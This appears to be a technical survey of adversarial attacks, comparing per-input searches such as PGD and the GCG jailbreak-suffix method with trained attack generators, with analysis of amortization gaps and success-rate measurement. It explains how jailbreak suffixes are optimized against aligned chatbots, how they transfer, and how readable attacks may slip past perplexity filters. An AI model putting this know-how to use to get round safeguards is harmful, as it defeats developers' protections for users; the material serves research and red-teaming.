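# Trained attack generators and per-input adversarial optimization

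## Two ways to search for inputs that make a model fail

An adversarial attack is a method for finding inputs on which a machine-learning model fails, such as an image that a classifier mislabels or a prompt that gets a chatbot to write something its developer trained it to refuse. Outsiders use these attacks to get around safeguards, and developers use them to find weaknesses before release. Most attacks work by per-input optimization, in which a program takes one image or request, searches for a change that makes the model fail on it, and starts over for the next one. The alternative is to train a second neural network, an attack generator, on many inputs until it can produce an attack for a new input in one or a few passes. This amortizes the search, because the attacker runs it once, during training, and stores the result in the generator's weights.

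### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, though it still resembles the original. The model under attack is the target model. In a well-known case that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a panda. After the attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, the classifier labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, and a person sees the same panda. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered version, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $d$ a measure of distance, the attacker wants

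$$d(x', x) < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x).$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it often limits the change to each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label.

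A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which in practice means the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to learn how a model performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but can also use transfer, by building an attack on a different model whose weights they have and then trying it on the target. Many real situations lie between white-box and black-box.

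### Per-input optimization on images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem for a single image as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ is the target model's weights, $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all changes within the budget. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adjusts $\delta$ to raise the loss while keeping $\theta$ fixed, unlike ordinary training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss.

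The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

PGD runs the current image through the target and computes the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which has one number per pixel estimating how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. PGD keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that should raise the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four steps if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would move it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. Other pixels may change direction between steps,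 because PGD computes a new gradient for each new image.

If the loss is linear near the image, using only the signs of the gradient gives the best step under a per-pixel cap. A neural network's loss is curved, so many small steps work better than one large one.

The loss surface also has many separate peaks, so PGD might stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two standard collections of small pictures. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, even though the solutions lay far apart, at angles of about 90 degrees to one another. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they cannot exclude an isolated higher peak that none of the restarts found. For images, a thorough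 white-box search is therefore a fairly reliable benchmark for other attacks.

### Per-input optimization on text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. An attacker therefore cannot adjust a word by a small numerical amount and recompute the gradient.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known way around this. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix of a fixed number of tokens. Its loss is the negative log-probability that the model's response begins by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues chose this as a proxy for compliance because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

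The model receives each suffix token as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. One backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector, which gives an estimate of how the loss would change for every possible replacement. The estimate is accurate only for tiny changes to the vector, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimate can be wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It then picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats. These runs account for most of the computation.

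Small choices in the design of such a search greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open chatbot Vicuna produce specified harmful strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88 percent of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25 percent. So one search's failure on a prompt is poor evidence that no attack exists for it. These results don't provide the assurance that random restarts give for images.

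An attacker can also optimize one suffix against many requests and several models at once. Zou and colleagues did this, and their prompts transferred to commercial chatbots of 2023, succeeding up to 84 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1 percent of the time on Claude. Like a generator, a universal suffix spreads the computation used for search over many requests, but it is a fixed string and cannot adapt to each request.

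### Training one network to produce the attacks

A generator is a function $g$ with weights $\phi$ that takes an input and returns a change to it. The attacker now solves

$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + g_\phi(x, y), y)\big], \quad \text{with } g_\phi(x, y) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for every input}.$$

*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) compares training an attack generator with per-input search. Both maximize the model's loss, but per-input search can pick the best change for each input, while training maximizes the average loss using a single set of weights for all inputs. The generator's average loss can therefore at most equal what perfect separate searches would reach, and the shortfall is the amortization gap.

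A trained generator can sometimes match per-input optimization. Haldar and Song show that for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with two labels, the best attack under a cap on the change to each pixel depends only on the correct label, so a generator would need to store just two patterns. Against a deep network, the best change varies from image to image in complicated ways, and the generator has to learn that variation.

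In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained an early image generator using a penalty for the distance between the original and altered images instead of a hard budget. They added this to a second penalty that falls as the target's output approaches the one the attacker wants. In each training step, the generator alters an image, the target classifies the result, and the error signal passes back through the target to the generator. Training updates only the generator's weights.

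| | Per-input optimization | Attack generator |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | Pixels or tokens of one input | Weights of the generator |
| What stays fixed | Weights of the target | Weights of the target |
| Preparation | None | Training on many inputs, with access to the target |
| Access to the target for each new input | Gradients or outputs at every step | None |
| Work for each new input | PGD: one forward and one backward pass per step. GCG: one backward pass and many forward passes per step | One pass through the generator |

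An attacker can train a generator while the target is available and keep using it after losing access, an arrangement that some researchers call semi-white-box. However, the trained generator does not check its attacks against the target, so if an attack on a particular image falls just short, nothing in the procedure detects or corrects the failure.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) makes the same distinction for optimization in general. A fully amortized model predicts a solution without evaluating the objective on the given problem, while a semi-amortized model evaluates it, usually while improving the solution over several steps. Amortization can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In an example from statistical modelling, unrelated to attacks, Amos reports that a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them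 from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

For chatbots, the generator is a trained attacker, a language model that writes prompts. It usually learns from a score on the target's reply, without a gradient from the target, so researchers often train it by reinforcement learning.

### Why a tester may want many failures

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do. A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but the developer learns little from it about other weaknesses, and a fix for that one prompt may leave them all in place.

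In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a target chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive answers. They wanted the questions to be varied, so as to cover many kinds of failure, and to read like natural language, so that the failures would resemble what users might meet. They note that gradient-based search can produce nonsensical strings of characters. In their simplest experiment, which did not train the question-writing model, the chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7 percent of half a million questions. That makes the method a weak attack but a useful test, because it gave the developers 18,444 failures to sort into groups, and the groups pointed to repairs, such as removing certain passages from the chatbot's training data.

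### What an attack success rate measures

Attacks are usually scored by their attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this name is misleading for chatbots, because the figure normally gives the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, however many attempts each one took. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

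One published comparison allowed its own method 392 sampled responses per request and GCG only one, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. To show how much repetition alone can do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests with no attack added to the chatbot Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The number of tries matters a good deal when evaluating generators, because they can produce hundreds of prompts with the compute needed for one search. A fair comparison has to fix either the number of tries or the total compute, and state which.

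Every success rate also depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting any response that contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so even gibberish counts as a success. Judges that are language models make subtler errors, which can distort comparisons between systems even when the judge is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half the requests and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge undercounts failures for one system and overcounts them for the other. They suspect a similar bias in comparisons between kinds of attack. Nonsense suffixes may confuse the target into rambling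 answers that a judge wrongly marks as harmful, which would inflate GCG's rate relative to that of an attacker writing plain English.

### The common claim and the questions inside it

Trained generators are usually said to produce more varied but weaker attacks than per-input optimization. Baluja and Fischer credit their generator with "exceptional diversity of output". They describe attacks that run a full optimizer on each image as slower and more powerful, but they are comparing these with faster gradient methods, not with generators. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeated that generators are fast and produce diverse examples. Wiyatno and colleagues did too, attributing the diversity to the expressiveness of neural networks, and added that the attacks transfer poorly unless the generator trains against several targets at once.

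One attack can be called weaker than another only when both are tested on the same inputs, with the same budget, access and number of tries, and scored by the same judge. An attack's strength against the model it was built for is also a separate measure from its strength after transfer to another model.

Variety is harder to define, because researchers measure it differently. *NAG* (2017), which presents another generator of image perturbations, counts perturbations as diverse when they push one image towards different wrong labels. Perez and colleagues measure how much wording their test questions share. A generator with no source of randomness gives only one attack per image, even if its attacks vary widely between images. PGD can give many attacks on the same image when it starts from different random points.

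Naturalness is also separate from variety, since a highly varied set of prompts can consist entirely of gibberish. Some defences filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability, so readable attacks may get past defences that block gibberish.

If training the generator takes $T$ units of compute, each generated attack takes $g$, and each fresh search takes $s$, the generator uses less total compute than searching only after about $T/(s-g)$ inputs. Whenever the developer changes the target model, the generator may need retraining, which restarts the count.

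## What is lost when one network must attack every input

An attack generator uses one set of weights for every input, so even the best one can do no better on average than a perfect search run separately on each input. Because real searches are imperfect, a generator can still outperform them in practice.

### Why a perfect search is at least as strong

Consider three attackers who face the same target with the same budget. One picks a single change and applies it to every input, as Zou and colleagues did with their universal suffix. Another trains a generator. The last finds the exact best change for each input, an ideal that real programs only approach. The highest average losses they can reach always come in this order:

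$$\underbrace{\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]}_{\text{one change for all}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+g_\phi(x,y), y)\big]}_{\text{best generator}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]}_{\text{perfect search}}.$$

For any weights $\phi$ and any input, the generator's output is one of the permitted changes, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss that a permitted change produces on that input. This holds for every input, so it also holds on average, for every $\phi$ including the best one. This proves the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality assumes that some weights make the generator ignore its input and always output the best universal change. The best generator therefore does at least as well as that change.

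Suppose an attacker can make one of two changes, A or B, to each of two images. On the first image, A gives a loss of 10 and B a loss of 2. On the second, A gives 3 and B gives 9. A perfect search uses A on the first and B on the second, for an average loss of 9.5. A generator can match this if it can tell the images apart. Otherwise, its best option is to use A on both, which averages 6.5.

The proof does not depend on images or on a particular loss. If the score is 1 when the target fails and 0 otherwise, the averages become success rates and keep the same order. For a chatbot, the attacker can choose from a set of permitted prompts, and the expected score of the reply replaces the loss.

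The same inequality appears in variational inference, a statistical method that fits a simple probability distribution over the hidden causes of an observation. Fitting a separate distribution for every observation is slow, so researchers often train a network to predict the result. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the loss from this shortcut as the result of pulling the maximum out of the expectation, which is the step from the right-hand side above to the middle.

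### When the three attackers tie

The best generator matches a perfect search if it outputs one of the best changes for practically every input. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that some function from inputs to altered inputs achieves this, with a separate function allowed for each label, if the loss is upper semi-continuous. This means that the loss at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby, which is true of any continuous loss, the usual kind for neural networks. Under this condition, the average of the per-input worst-case losses equals the highest average loss that such functions can reach. Pydi and Jog also show that letting the function choose at random doesn't raise this average.

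Replacing a per-input search with a function weakens the attack only because the attacker must use a network of limited size and train it on limited data.

All three attackers do equally well when the target is linear and the attacker always pushes the score in the same direction. Suppose the target computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and the attacker wants to raise it. A change $\delta$ raises the score by $w^\top \delta$ for every image. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$ and none is clipped at black or white, the best change is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which raises every score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Searching separately for each image would find the same change every time, so it gains nothing.

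In an untargeted attack on a linear classifier with two labels, the universal change does worse than per-input search. The attacker wants to raise the score of images from one class and lower the score of images from the other. Any single change that helps with one class hurts equally with the other, so if the classes are equally common, its average benefit to the attacker is zero. A generator can still match a perfect search with only the two patterns that Haldar and Song derived for logistic regression, one for each label. Against a deep network, the best direction differs from image to image, and the generator usually does worse than per-input search too.

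### Where the amortization gap comes from

Let $V(\phi)$ be the average loss that a generator with weights $\phi$ achieves on new inputs, and $V^*$ the average for a perfect search. Training delivers some weights $\hat\phi$. Three other quantities help to locate the shortfall: $V_{\text{info}}$, the best average that any function could reach using only the information the generator receives; $\phi^\circ$, the best weights for the chosen network on new inputs; and $\phi_n$, the weights that do best on the $n$ training inputs. The amortization gap is then

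$$V^* - V(\hat\phi) = \underbrace{V^* - V_{\text{info}}}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{info}} - V(\phi^\circ)}_{\text{limited capacity}} + \underbrace{V(\phi^\circ) - V(\phi_n)}_{\text{failure on new inputs}} + \underbrace{V(\phi_n) - V(\hat\phi)}_{\text{imperfect training}}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Only the imperfect-training term can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes gives weights that fit the training inputs less closely but work better on new ones.

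A generator with limited capacity may have no setting of its weights that produces the best change for every input. A larger network can shrink this part of the gap between the generator and per-input optimization. However, it can also fit peculiarities of the training inputs, which makes its attacks worse on new ones. The usual remedy for this overfitting is more training data. Imperfect training also contributes to the gap, and optimizing the generator's weights better or for longer can reduce that part.

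A larger generator can't make up for missing information about its target. If a developer updates the target model and the generator can't tell which version it is attacking, it must use the same change against both, even if each version has a different weakness.

The same problem arises in variational inference. As *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) explains, a network that lacks relevant information has to give one answer to cases that need different ones, and extra capacity doesn't improve the compromise. In a time-series example from *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023), even a relatively large network could not close the gap when given only the current observation, while a relatively small one closed it when also given the previous observation.

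By Pydi and Jog's result, the information term is zero if the target never changes and the generator receives the whole input and its label. Feedback from the target would still help in practice, because it corrects errors from the other sources. After a bad step, PGD can recover by computing a new gradient at the new point, while a generator stops after its single answer. For amortized optimization in general, Amos suggests flagging poor solutions when checking them takes little compute, and solving those problems again with an ordinary optimizer. An attacker who can query the target could do the same.

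### How accurate the guesses must be

A generator can capture much of the possible increase in loss and still fail to change the target's answer. Suppose the loss is linear near an image, with gradient $h_i$ at pixel $i$, and each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. The best attack moves every pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the loss rises by

$$G^* = \epsilon \sum_i |h_i|.$$

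Now suppose the generator also moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ but guesses each sign correctly with probability $p$, regardless of the gradient's size there. A correct guess adds $\epsilon|h_i|$ to the loss and a wrong one subtracts the same amount, so the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \epsilon \sum_i |h_i|\,\big(p - (1-p)\big) = (2p-1)\,G^*.$$

Suppose the best attack raises the loss by 10, and the target's answer changes once the loss has risen by 6. A generator that moves 75 percent of pixels in the right direction raises the loss by only 5 on average, so it fails. It needs 80 percent to reach 6, and at 90 percent it raises the loss by 8 and succeeds. Guessing at random gains nothing on average because the correct and incorrect moves cancel out.

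If the errors are independent, these results vary little by chance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If their gradients are all the same size, the gain at 75 percent accuracy averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A real generator's errors are probably correlated, which would make the gain vary more.

Which signs the generator gets right also matters. Suppose half the pixels account for 90 percent of $G^*$, and the generator is right on 95 percent of these and 55 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 75 percent, but it gains 8.2 and succeeds. Training on the attack loss encourages this pattern because errors on pixels with large gradients reduce the gain most.

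The example also shows how a success rate can hide or exaggerate an amortization gap. If every image needs a rise of only 4, the generator that gains 5 succeeds as often as a perfect search, but if every image needs 6, the generator always fails and the perfect search always succeeds. While the loss stays linear, gains grow in proportion to $\epsilon$, so a generator with 75 percent accuracy matches a perfect search if it has twice the search's budget.

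In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on language models. They trained a linear regression to predict the gradient from a hidden state, the vector of numbers computed at an intermediate layer. The attack then moves the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, according to the signs of the predicted gradient. This avoids the backward pass but still requires running part of the target on each prompt. Ordinary users couldn't carry out this attack, because they can type tokens but can't alter embeddings.

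Each model was tested on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, that it had refused without an attack. The table gives the percentage of these requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Target | One step, exact gradient | One step, predicted gradient | Ten steps, exact gradient | Ten steps, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 35.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 11.6 | 72.1 | 18.7 |
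| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 49.3 | 15.4 |

With one step, the attack using predicted gradients had about half to four fifths the success rate of the attack using exact gradients. It was also much faster, producing 4.11 successes per second on Qwen3-4B instead of 0.65. Nine more steps greatly improved the exact-gradient attack but did little or nothing for the predicted-gradient attack. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that prediction errors compound from step to step.

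Predictions sometimes did better than exact gradients. On JailbreakBench, another set of requests, an attack on Qwen2.5-3B that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs succeeded 22 percent of the time with predictions and 8 percent with exact gradients. The attack that uses signs succeeded 4 percent of the time with predictions and 22 percent with exact gradients. A single step along the exact gradient is a weak attack, so beating it doesn't show that the predictions came close to the best possible change.

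Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients in GCG, the token search that shortlists replacements by gradient and then tests them on the target. The version with predictions succeeded on 50.9 percent of HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 49.4 percent for ordinary GCG. The rates were also close on the other two models. GCG chooses which replacement to keep by the target's true loss, so a poor prediction only wastes some of the tests. Even the exact gradient is only a rough guide to swapping whole tokens, which probably makes it easier to replace.

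### Training on solutions or on the attack loss

The attacker also has to choose what the generator should learn from. Amos distinguishes two kinds of training. In regression-based training, the attacker first solves many problems by ordinary search and then trains the network to reproduce the solutions. If $\delta^*(x)$ is the change that the search found for input $x$, the network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\delta^*(x) - g_\phi(x)\|^2\,\big].$$

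In objective-based training, the network generates its own changes to the inputs, and the attacker adjusts the network's weights to raise the loss that those changes produce. The attacker doesn't have to solve the optimization problem for any input beforehand.

Regression can produce a bad attack when an input has several equally good ones. Suppose an attack can change one pixel by $\delta$, anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$, and the loss it tries to maximize is $\delta^2$. Both $+1$ and $-1$ are perfect attacks. Across many similar images, a search might return each of them half the time, depending on its starting point. If the images don't indicate which one the search will return, a network trained to match its results minimizes squared error by outputting their average, 0, which is the worst possible attack. Always outputting 0 gives a squared error of 1, while always outputting $+1$ gives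 errors of 0 and 4, or 2 on average.

Training on the attack loss avoids this because the loss does not require the network to reproduce a particular solution. The gradient of $\delta^2$ is $2\delta$, so training pushes a slightly positive initial output up to $+1$ and a slightly negative one down to $-1$, both of which are perfect attacks. Only an output of exactly 0 would stay unchanged, and random starting weights make that unlikely.

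Image attacks have many separate solutions. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the solutions they found were about 90 degrees apart. If ten changes of equal length are at right angles to one another, their average is only about a third as long as each one, and it may not raise the loss much.

Squared error also penalizes all mistakes of the same size equally, even though one may barely affect the loss and another may ruin the attack. But regression doesn't need the target's gradient during training, and good solutions can lead the network to a high peak when following gradients would have left it stuck on a low one. Amos therefore recommends regression mainly for copying known solutions into a faster model, when those solutions are unique and don't take too much computation. The gradient predictor of Ciosek and colleagues fits this description, because the gradient at a given point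 has a single value, even where several attacks are equally good.

Averaging is less of a problem for a language model trained on successful prompts than for a network that must return a single point. The language model predicts a probability for each possible next token, so it can give two good prompts a probability of one half each and then sample one of them.

### When prediction is likely to work

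Amos finds that fully amortized models, which never evaluate the objective on the problem at hand, tend to work best when solutions are predictable from the problem, the range of problems is fairly narrow, and a solution usually consists of no more than hundreds or thousands of numbers. A change to a 32-by-32 colour image is within that size, at 3,072 numbers, but a change to a 224-by-224 image, a common size for larger classifiers, far exceeds it, at about 150,000. However, neighbouring pixels are related in ways that an image network can exploit.

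Text fits the framework less well. Amos's tutorial covers continuous problems and leaves out discrete ones because learning from gradients is often impossible for them. A small change to a request can also change which prompts work against the target, so the solutions are hard to predict. However, a trained attacker usually starts as a language model that already writes fluent text, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch which strings of tokens are plausible.

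Users of the predictions must also be able to tolerate errors. A tester collecting thousands of failures loses little when a generator misses some requests, but an attacker who cares about one particular request may need a more exact method. Amos notes that amortized models typically can't match the accuracy of standard optimizers, and that most of their successes come from problems that an ordinary method could already solve one at a time.

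If the generator's prediction isn't accurate enough on its own, the attacker can use a semi-amortized model. For an image attack, the generator supplies the first perturbation and PGD refines it. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), for instance, trains a perturbation generator whose outputs can serve either as finished attacks or as starting points for gradient-based ones.

The attacker can train the generator to produce such a starting point in two ways. One is to train the generator by itself and add the later steps only when using it, which Amos calls warm-starting. The other is to include the steps in training, so that the generator learns to produce changes that will be good after refinement. The change that is best on its own may be at a local maximum that further steps can't leave, while a weaker one may lead to a higher maximum. Training through the steps takes more memory and computation,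 because the attacker must compute how a small change in the starting point affects every step after it.

### A precedent from variational inference

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) provides the clearest early measurement of an amortization gap. A variational autoencoder contains two networks trained together. The decoder turns a short hidden code into an image. The encoder predicts which codes could have produced a given image, giving a mean and a variance for each number in the code. It plays the same role as an attack generator because it does this in one pass.

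For an image $x$, let $\log p(x)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to it. Computing this exactly is too hard, so training uses a lower bound $B(q)$ that depends on the predicted distribution $q$. The bound is highest when $q$ fits well. If $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted kind for that image, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x) - B(q) = \underbrace{\big(B(q^*) - B(q)\big)}_{\text{amortization gap}} + \underbrace{\big(\log p(x) - B(q^*)\big)}_{\text{approximation gap}}.$$

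The approximation gap arises because even the best simple distribution may not have the right shape, and the amortization gap because the encoder doesn't find that best distribution.

To measure the two, Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders and then kept the decoders fixed. For each image in a sample, they ignored the encoder's output and optimized the mean and variance from a standard starting point until the bound stopped improving, which gave an estimate of $B(q^*)$. To estimate $\log p(x)$, they ran two computationally intensive sampling methods, each of which gives a lower bound, and took the higher result. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) in which every colour value is either 0 or 1.

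| Images | Total gap, in nats | Amortization gap, in nats | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.77 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.28 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Reduced CIFAR-10 | 52.22 | 37.47 | 72% |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. These figures are for simple bell-shaped distributions and images the encoder had seen in training, so they don't reflect failure on new inputs. The encoder's errors still made up about half of the gap on the easiest images and most of it on the hardest.

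Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units in each hidden layer reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. In another test, Cremer and colleagues kept one MNIST decoder and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, which can only compute linear functions of the image. The gap was 43.22 nats.

Larger encoders also overfitted, so some of the improvement disappeared on images they had not seen. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) used this observation in *Amortized Inference Regularization* to argue for restricting the encoder. They added noise to its input during training, which forced it to give similar outputs for similar images. With one version of this method, the total gap on new MNIST images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, but on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it rose slightly from 12.03 to 12.56. The decoder changed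 along with the encoder in these experiments, so the figures don't isolate the encoder's errors.

The analogy with attacks is close because in both cases one network predicts the solutions to many related optimization problems, and the amortization gap is the difference between its score and the best score on each problem. The gap also has the same sources, so the findings about capacity and overfitting should apply qualitatively to attacks. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) describes a remedy that should apply too, which is to start from the network's answer and refine it for each data point. The sizes of the gaps don't carry over, since a gap in nats can't be converted into an attack success rate.

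The approximation gap has no real counterpart in attacks. The nearest thing is the extra loss an attacker could cause by ignoring the perturbation budget, but the budget is part of the problem's definition, so even a perfect search has to respect it. The encoders in these experiments also had an easier task than attack generators in one respect, since they predicted about 100 numbers per image, far fewer than the 3,072 in a change to a small colour image.

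The biggest difference is that an autoencoder's decoder trains alongside its encoder. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts to the kind of distribution the encoder can express, which makes the encoder's task easier. An attacker's target usually stays fixed, and if the developer trains it against the generator, it learns to resist the attacks.

### When the generator beats a real search

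Cremer and colleagues estimated the best distribution with an optimizer that may have stopped before reaching it, so the true amortization gaps may be somewhat larger than the measured ones. Every comparison of attacks has the same problem, because nobody knows the best attack on a deep network exactly, and researchers instead compare the generator with a search that may also fall short.

The search gap is the amount by which that real search misses the best attack. If $V_{\text{search}}$ is the average loss it reaches, then

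$$V(\hat\phi) - V_{\text{search}} = \underbrace{\big(V^* - V_{\text{search}}\big)}_{\text{search gap}} - \underbrace{\big(V^* - V(\hat\phi)\big)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The generator does better on average whenever the search gap is the larger gap. Suppose again that the best attack raises the loss by 10 and the target fails at an increase of 6, but the loss is no longer linear, so a search can stall. If the search stops at 5 and the generator reaches 8, only the generator succeeds, though it falls 2 short of the best attack. This doesn't contradict the inequality at the start, which compares the generator with a perfect search.

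A search can perform poorly because it stops too soon. In the experiments of Ciosek and colleagues, going from one step to ten with exact gradients raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 24.5 to 72.1 percent, so the one-step search was at least 47.6 points below what was possible. A generator with a 50 percent success rate on the same requests would have outperformed the one-step attack but not the ten-step one.

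More steps don't help a search that has settled on a low peak, but a generator may get past that peak by using what it learned from other inputs. Suppose that all inputs have a high peak in the same direction, where the loss is 10, and that half of them also have a low peak on the way there, where the loss is 4. A search that starts from the original input and only climbs will stop at the low peak on half the inputs, for an average loss of 7. When a generator is trained on all the inputs, those without a low peak also push it towards the high one. If that push is strong enough, and the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, the generator can reach the high peak on every input and average 10. Amos also raises the possibility that an amortized optimizer may do well where gradient search does poorly, because it can use information from other problems. Restarting the search from random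 points might also get past the low peak, but it would take more computation for each input.

A tie between a generator and a per-input search therefore doesn't prove that the generator is close to optimal, since both may fall short by the same amount. If the generator wins, the search must have missed a better attack. For white-box attacks on images, Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that the search gap is usually small, so a generator's shortfall against a thorough PGD attack is a fair estimate of its amortization gap. For text, the search gap can be very large. AutoPrompt, for example, failed on most of the harmful strings that GCG could produce. A trained attacker can therefore beat a per-prompt search without coming close to the best possible attack.

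## Networks that generate image perturbations

Researchers built the first widely cited attack generators between 2017 and 2020 to fool image classifiers. They mostly tested them on undefended classifiers, where even crude attacks often succeed, so the high success rates from that period are weak evidence of how generators compare with a thorough search. The best evidence comes from a public challenge on a digit classifier trained to resist attack, where a generator clearly beat one run of PGD and roughly tied with PGD restarted many times.

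### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer called their 2017 generator an Adversarial Transformation Network. It takes an image $x$ and returns a complete altered image $x'$, which should make the target choose a particular wrong label $t$. If $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the target gives to the labels, training minimizes

$$\beta\, L_2(x', x) + L_2\big(f(x'),\, r(f(x), t)\big),$$

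where $L_2$ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. These are the two penalties described earlier, one for changing the image and one for missing $r(f(x), t)$, the output that the attacker wants. The weight $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts relative to fooling the target.

Baluja and Fischer used a goal they call reranking, which is gentler than requiring a probability of 1 on label $t$. Suppose the target gives a picture of a 3 a probability of 0.6 of being a 3, 0.3 of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 7, and the attacker wants it classified as a 7. Reranking raises the probability of a 7 to 1.5 times the highest probability, or 0.9, and then divides all three probabilities by their new total of 1.8. The desired output is 0.50 for the 7, 0.33 for the 3 and 0.17 for the 8. The other labels keep their order, so the generator should succeed with smaller changes to the image. The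 method also works on unlabelled images, because it uses only the target's outputs.

Baluja and Fischer built two variants. A perturbing network computes a change and adds it to the image. An autoencoding network redraws the whole image, with the adversarial changes included.

They first attacked a small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, using autoencoding networks of three designs. For each design and each value of $\beta$, they trained ten generators, one for each digit that they wanted the classifier to report wrongly. The table gives the average percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

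| Generator design | $\beta = 0.010$ | $\beta = 0.005$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1 | 84.1 | 95.9 |
| Convolutional, with a fully connected output | 61.8 | 77.7 | 89.2 |
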